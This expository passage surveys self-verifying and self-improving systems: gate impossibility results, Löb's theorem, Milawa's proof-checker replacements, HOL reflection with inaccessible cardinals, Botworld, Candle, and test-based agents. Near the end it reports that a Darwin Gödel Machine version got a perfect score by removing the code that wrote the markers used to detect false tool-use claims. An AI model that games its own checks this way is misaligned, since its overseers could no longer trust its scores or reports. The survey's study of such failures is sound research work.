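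*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason why an automatic gate cannot be perfect. The paper counts a program as good if it outputs 1 on input 0, and an update as an improvement if it replaces a bad program with a good one. Suppose a gate always reaches a decision and accepts exactly the improvements. Someone can then write a program that runs the gate on its own code, as a proposed replacement for a bad program. The program outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong.

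For a gate that evaluates single updates, this result is close to Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. They extend it to gates that only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and to gates that use randomness and may err up to a third of the time. A gate that accepts an update only with a proof from a sound system never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many good ones. The theorems do not cover gates that rely on consulting a person.

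A time limit on testing defeats this trick, since a program that has to run the whole gate can't finish in time. But with a time limit, a series of updates can make a program worse without any trick. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, all too slowly for the limit. An update makes it solve one task quickly and stop solving another. The score rises from 0 to 1, so the gate accepts the update, although the program now solves only nine tasks. After five such updates, the score is 5 and the program solves only five tasks. Occasional tests with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

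### Probable judgements instead of proofs

AI systems that act in the world mostly rely on estimates. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but argue that it is the natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code when a system needs very high confidence. They also point out that Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid Löb's theorem by replacing proofs with probabilities, but their scheme allowed the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

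This reply is convincing about the button, because the argument for waiting needs only trust in the next version's reasoning, and that trust need not come from proofs. It is less convincing about the obstacle itself. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They count an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation would arise.

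Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that results depend only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation determines the whole policy and no version of the agent has to trust another.

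In a more realistic theorem, the agent chooses each action separately. It does not know what it will do later, only that it will follow the same decision rule. It again has no reason to modify itself, but the assumptions are strong. Each self-modification may change only one response. The agent also must not underestimate the value of its best later action, even though it does not yet know which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows errors in these estimates as long as they shrink on average as the agent learns.

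*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) takes a more practical approach. Its system accepts an update when test results support it strongly enough, and limits the total risk of error across all updates. For instance, an allowance of 1% could be divided into 0.5% for the first update, 0.25% for the second, and so on, so that the sum never exceeds 1%. Wu and colleagues have tried the method on numerical and synthetic problems, and describe its guarantees as weaker than those of proofs. The guarantees cover only the measure of success that people specify, so they would not prevent the decline Moser and colleagues describe, where the measured score rises while the program gets worse.

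## How have systems been built to verify their own replacements?

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis wrote for a 2009 dissertation, replaces its own proof checker ten times, mostly to make long proofs shorter and quicker to check. It requires a proof before each replacement. Later researchers tried to let the rest of the system change too, including the rule for accepting replacements, but this was much harder.

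### Milawa

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes Milawa as a simplified relative of ACL2. It uses a first-order logic of recursive functions, and almost every function in the logic is also a Lisp program. About half of the kernel's 1,700 lines define the original proof checker, which accepts only proofs that spell out every step in the basic rules of the logic. The rest mainly handle commands, including "switch", which installs a new proof checker.

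Spelled-out proofs are long. Suppose we have proved A ∨ B and want B ∨ A. Milawa has no basic rule for swapping the two sides, but it has a "cut" rule that takes X ∨ Y and ¬X ∨ Z to Y ∨ Z. The proof therefore needs two more steps:

1. ¬A ∨ A, which is a basic rule of the logic.
2. B ∨ A, by cut from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ A. (X and Z are both A, and Y is B.)

Milawa's second checker, called level 2, accepts the swap as a single step. Before the kernel switches to any new checker, somebody has to prove what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim:

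∀x ∀P. New(x, P) → ∃p. Old(p, P)

New(x, P) means that the new checker accepts x as a proof of P, and Old(p, P) means that the original checker accepts p as a proof of P. If the new checker accepts a proof of P, then P also has a fully spelled-out proof that the original checker would accept, even if nobody writes it down.

To prove this for the swap, Davis wrote a function that takes any proof of A ∨ B and adds the two steps above. He then proved that the original checker always accepts the resulting proof. Once that has been proved, the function never has to run. The same method works for elaborate algorithms, such as a rewriter that uses known equations to simplify formulas. Davis wrote a slow rewriter that records its steps and a fast one that doesn't. He proved that both reach the same results, and that the slow one's records can always be expanded into full proofs.

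Davis could not go straight from the original checker to the final one, because a spelled-out proof of the final fidelity claim would have been far too big. Even the proof for level 2 took up 1.7 gigabytes. But each new checker makes the next proof shorter. Davis and Myreen measured the effect on one moderately difficult theorem:

| Level | What the checker newly accepts as one step | Time to check the theorem |
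|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules only | No proof, because building one took more than 25 gigabytes of memory |
| 2 | Simple logical steps, such as the swap | Nearly 9 hours |
| 7 | Splitting a goal into cases | 31 minutes |
| 9 | Rewriting with equations that have no conditions | 7 minutes |
| 11 | All of Milawa's remaining proof methods | Under 3 minutes |

### Why Löb's theorem does not get in the way

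Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving, for every P, that P is true if the system proves it. The fidelity claim is only that P has another proof if it has one already, not that P is true. If the new checker is identical to the old one, the claim becomes "if P has a proof, then P has a proof", which any logic can prove.

After a switch, the kernel records a statement as a theorem whenever the new checker accepts a proof of it. This is justified if the fidelity claim is true, which it is if Milawa's logic proves only true statements. That cannot be proved in Milawa's logic itself, but people can prove it in a stronger logic.

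The fidelity claim prevents Milawa from becoming logically stronger, because a checker with a new axiom that the basic rules cannot prove would fail it. The claim limits only what a checker may accept, so one that rejected every proof would pass. Davis also made each level accept all the steps of the levels below it, so level 11 can prove exactly the same theorems as level 1, given enough time and memory.

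The switch command also never changes, so Milawa does not have to prove anything about its rule for accepting replacements.

### Verifying Milawa down to machine code

Davis and Myreen used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's code follows the logic, and that the runtime executes this code correctly. Ordinary Lisp runtimes have many megabytes of source code, so Davis and Myreen wrote a small one, Jitawa, with 8,200 verified machine instructions. Jitawa compiles new functions as it runs, because each new proof checker arrives as part of the input and would run too slowly if it were not compiled.

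For the switch command, they proved an invariant: the current checker accepts only formulas that the basic rules can prove. The original checker satisfies it, and the conditions for a switch preserve it. By induction, it holds after any number of switches. Their final theorem therefore covers every checker that anybody might install, not just Davis's ten:

∀input. every theorem that Milawa prints when given this input is true

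The fidelity claim is about a function in the logic, but the kernel runs a Lisp program, so the invariant depends on the two matching. The kernel creates both from the same definition and rejects any later redefinition of the program. It also keeps the print command out of the logic, since otherwise a new checker could print a false statement and label it a theorem.

The final theorem allows Milawa to stop with an error message, for example when it runs out of memory, so a program that always stopped at once with an error would also satisfy it. Davis and Myreen therefore ran the whole sequence of ten replacements on Jitawa. The run took five days and produced no error.

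The verification found no way to prove a false statement, but it did uncover two minor bugs in the text of Davis's dissertation, which many careful people had read. Users still have to trust HOL4, the model of the processor, the operating system and a small C program that starts Jitawa. Developing and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years.

### HOL inside HOL

HOL4 could verify Milawa because HOL is a stronger logic than Milawa's. Verifying a system based on HOL requires something stronger than HOL. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison verified a detailed model of HOL Light's kernel, without the part that handles definitions. According to Davis and Myreen, he used HOL with an extra axiom to prove that ordinary HOL is consistent, and ordinary HOL to prove that HOL with one axiom removed is consistent. Ramana Kumar and colleagues later added definitions and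 proved the larger system sound.

Such work involves two copies of the logic, inner HOL and outer HOL. People use outer HOL to reason about inner HOL. A formula of inner HOL is data, a tree of symbols. Each type stands for a non-empty set, and each term stands for a member of such a set. The soundness theorem is that every formula provable in inner HOL is true in every model of inner HOL's axioms.

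The theorem assumes that there is a type μ whose members behave like the sets of ordinary set theory. If outer HOL is consistent, it cannot prove that such a type exists, because it could then prove its own consistency.

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar wanted a reflection principle stating that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ. The soundness theorem alone doesn't provide this. If φ is about outer HOL's numbers, soundness shows only that φ is true of inner HOL's numbers, which are sets in μ.

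They therefore built a model that copies outer HOL. Each number n has its own set in μ, and the inner version of "add one" takes the set for n to the set for n + 1. Their program starts from the smallest parts of a formula φ and works upwards, proving at each stage that the inner and outer versions correspond. The result is a proof that the inner version of φ is true in this model exactly when φ is true.

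*New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein worked, says the project was partly meant to find practical difficulties that theory alone might not reveal. The most important was polymorphism, which lets one symbol work at many types. For example, "length" applies to lists of numbers and to lists of truth values. Each of these uses needs its own counterpart in the model, and the program keeps the counterparts apart by labelling each set with its type. It builds counterparts only for the finitely many uses that the given formula needs.

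### What is a strongly inaccessible cardinal?

Instead of assuming a type that behaves like set theory, Fallenstein and Kumar assume that μ is very large. A cardinal is the size of a set. The size of X is strongly inaccessible if X meets three conditions:

- X is uncountable, so it has more members than there are natural numbers.
- If a subset of X is smaller than X, then the set of all its subsets is also smaller than X.
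- If we combine subsets that are each smaller than X, and there are fewer of them than X has members, the result is smaller than X.

The natural numbers meet the last two conditions, because a finite set has only finitely many subsets and combining finitely many finite sets gives a finite set. Similarly, taking all the subsets of a smaller set, or combining a smaller number of smaller sets, never produces a strongly inaccessible set. The real numbers fail the second condition because the natural numbers, a smaller set, have as many subsets as there are real numbers.

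The usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, because it would supply a model of those same axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar proved in HOL4 that if μ has such a size, its members can play the role of sets. The assumption is stronger than they need, but set theorists know it well, so people can judge it more easily than a list of special conditions. If Inacc(μ) means that the size of μ is strongly inaccessible, the reflection principle is

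(Inacc(μ) ∧ μ is larger than the type of individuals) → (Prov(φ) → φ)

where Prov refers to inner HOL and φ is any formula that does not mention μ. The formula φ may even be false. The principle then implies that inner HOL does not prove it.

This is one step of descending trust because the assumption about μ in outer HOL justifies relying on proofs in plain HOL, but those proofs cannot use that assumption.

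### Making the step repeatable

An operating system might be allowed to install updates of itself but never to overwrite a certain file. If no update may change the update mechanism, one reflection principle is enough. Fallenstein and Kumar also wanted to allow updates that change the mechanism, so an early version has to approve a later one that may have different rules for approving updates. For this they adapted model polymorphism, a method Fallenstein and Soares had described on paper.

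The method uses a series of assumptions about large sets, called LCA(0), LCA(1) and so on:

LCA(0, X) means that X is at least as large as the type of individuals

LCA(t+1, X) means Inacc(X) ∧ ∃Q. Q ⊆ X ∧ Q is smaller than X ∧ LCA(t, Q)

LCA(t) is short for LCA(t, μ). LCA(2) means that μ is strongly inaccessible and contains a smaller strongly inaccessible set, which contains a still smaller set large enough to hold all the individuals. In general, LCA(t) requires t strongly inaccessible sets, one inside another.

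Suppose inner HOL proves LCA(t) → φ, where φ mentions no such type. Under LCA(t+1), μ is large enough to supply a model of inner HOL and contains a smaller set Q that satisfies LCA(t). Interpreting μ as Q makes LCA(t) true in the model. By soundness, LCA(t) → φ is also true in the model, so φ is true there and therefore outside it. Reflection thus raises the assumption from LCA(t) to LCA(t+1).

Now let Safe(t, v) mean that version v of the operating system, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely through t updates. Fallenstein and Kumar's program proves this reflection principle, in which t is a variable:

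∀v. Prov(∀t. LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)) → (∀t. LCA(t+1) → Safe(t, v))

Let the initial version, v₀, install an update v only if it comes with a proof in inner HOL of

∀t. LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)

We want to prove the same formula for v₀. When t is 0, ordinary verification is enough, because Safe(0, v₀) concerns only what v₀ does before any update. For t + 1 updates, the argument is as follows:

1. Assume LCA(t+1), and suppose that v₀ installs v.
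2. Because v₀ demands a proof, inner HOL proves ∀t. LCA(t) → Safe(t, v).
3. By the reflection principle, LCA(t+1) → Safe(t, v).
4. We have assumed LCA(t+1), so v is safe through t updates.
5. Installing v was itself one update, so v₀ is safe through t + 1.

Reflection raises the number in LCA by one, but v has to be safe through one fewer update than v₀. These changes cancel, so the result for v₀ is ∀t. LCA(t) → Safe(t, v₀), the same condition that v₀'s successor must meet. The successor can therefore have the same kind of update mechanism, and its proof can use the same argument.

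Unlike in descending trust, every version here uses the same logic and proves a formula of the same form. For two updates, we assume LCA(2). v₀ installs v₁, which has to be safe through one update. The proof that came with v₁ guarantees this if LCA(1) is true, and reflection turns that condition into LCA(2), which we assumed. The numbers still decrease from version to version, but only in our reasoning about a given t.

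To conclude that v₀ is safe through any number of updates, people have to assume LCA(t) for every t. HOL cannot prove this, and the versions never have to prove it. Fallenstein and Kumar note that it is easy to construct a model of HOL in which it is true, given set theory with a Mahlo cardinal. This is a strongly inaccessible cardinal so large that the number of strongly inaccessible cardinals below it equals the cardinal itself. Assuming that a Mahlo cardinal exists is much stronger than they need, but set theorists often make this assumption.

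If one of these assumptions were contradictory, the guarantee would fail in the same way as the proof about a short-circuited inverter. For example, if LCA(5) were false for every type, then LCA(t) → Safe(t, v) would be true for every t from 5 upwards, whatever v did, so the proofs would not establish safety through five or more updates. Set theorists have worked with strongly inaccessible cardinals for almost a century without finding a contradiction.

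### Two tests for a new proof checker

Fallenstein and Kumar suggest using their method to build a version of HOL that can replace its own proof checker, like Milawa. It would apply a different test:

Milawa's test: if the new checker accepts a proof of P, the old rules can prove P.

The suggested test: if the new checker accepts a proof of P, P is true.

Milawa's syntactic test compares only what the two checkers can prove, while the suggested semantic test depends on what P means. Suppose a new checker has the extra axiom "HOL is consistent". If HOL is consistent, it cannot prove this axiom, so the new checker fails Milawa's test. But if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, HOL has a model and the axiom is true, so the checker can pass the semantic test.

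Fallenstein and Kumar left a practical comparison of the two tests to future work. Milawa's test seems better for most purposes, because it allows the faster checkers that a growing system is likely to need and doesn't depend on assumptions about enormous sets. The semantic test is necessary only if the system must gain axioms as well as speed.

### Botworld

With a grant of $36,750, Kumar and Fallenstein set out to build an agent that uses model polymorphism. They chose Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram other robots. A robot's program is part of this world, so the robot can replace it. They wanted to build a robot that could replace itself with a provably safe robot of the same general design. "Safe" might mean, for instance, that nothing destroys a particular robot.

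The robot has an untrusted suggester and a verifier. Kumar and Fallenstein defined Botworld in HOL and wrote the robots' programs in CakeML. To compare a proposed action with the default, they describe the world with a gap for the robot's action. Filling the gap with each action gives the two futures to compare.

By early 2017 they had a definition of Botworld, a design for the agent and part of a proof that the design works. Kumar and Fallenstein reported several obstacles:

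- The agent has to run whatever program its suggester currently is, but CakeML had no verified way to run a program that arrives as data. They had to copy the suggester's code into the agent's own program instead.
- Candle, the verified theorem prover that was to check the proofs, was unfinished.
- Each proof from the suggester has to include definitions of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism, all inside Candle's copy of the logic. The reflection program from 2015 slowed down more than proportionally as the number of definitions grew.

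Kumar thought the agent could be built but would take more effort than expected. He estimated four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into CakeML and the other tools the agent needed.

### What later work solved

Candle is now complete. Abrahamsson (2022), in *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, explains that people usually argue that a system like Candle is sound by appealing to the type system of its programming language. Candle's developers instead proved directly that only the kernel can produce theorems, whatever code users enter. According to Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025), in *Candle*, the final result is that every fact the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* adds that "exports" refers to a special output channel controlled by the kernel. Milawa needed a similar precaution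 with its print command.

*Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, 2023) solves the problem of running new programs by adding an operation called Eval to CakeML. Eval compiles a new program while the old one is running, places the machine code after the existing code in memory, and runs it. Old and new code can call each other.

The proof was the difficult part because each of the compiler's intermediate languages needs a definition of what it means to run a block of new machine code. Sewell and colleagues' definition uses a list of all the programs that the run will evaluate. Under this definition, running a block means taking the next program from the list, checking that it compiles to exactly that block, and then doing what the program does. The list exists only in the proof, so the real computer doesn't have to predict these programs.

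Eval works only on Linux computers with 64-bit x86 processors, and it never frees the memory that new code occupies. An agent that kept replacing itself would therefore eventually run out of memory and stop. The proof also doesn't cover the steps that give the processor permission to execute the new code.

The size of the suggester's proofs remains a problem. Kumar and Fallenstein began a new reflection program that treats as many definitions as possible as axioms, but they called this only partial progress. AI agents that write proofs could probably do much of the work that Kumar estimated, but they would not make the reflection program itself faster. One programmer's unreviewed project based on Candle, emberian's *svenvs* (2026), still relies on the assumption that the system can safely adopt a checker with a stronger logic.

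### Agents that rely on tests

The best-known self-improving AI agents of recent years do not prove anything about their successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but replaces the proofs with tests. It starts with a program that uses a language model to write code, and has this program modify its own code to improve it. The system tests each new version on a set of programming tasks. It keeps the versions that still work in an archive and picks later parents from there, favouring those with high scores. The language model doesn't change. On SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, the best score rose from 20% to 50%.

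A proof could hardly have replaced these tests, because nobody has formally defined what makes a better programmer. Milawa can require proofs because the property it needs, that a replacement accepts only what the basic rules prove, can be stated exactly.

The same project also shows how a test can fail. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop a version from falsely claiming to have run tools. They detected these claims using special markers in the record of tool use. One new version got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, although it had been told not to change the markers. The score rose because the agent could edit part of what the test measured. Milawa's kernel blocks the corresponding trick by rejecting any attempt to redefine its functions.

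Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues found in 2025 that a version's test score may also be a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be, so their Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a version by how well its descendants do on the tests. Safe(t, v) also takes descendants into account, but it covers every version that v could permit within t updates, while the tests cover only those the system has already built.

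Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits. The agents could rewrite their own code but not these restrictions, which therefore served as a fixed guard.
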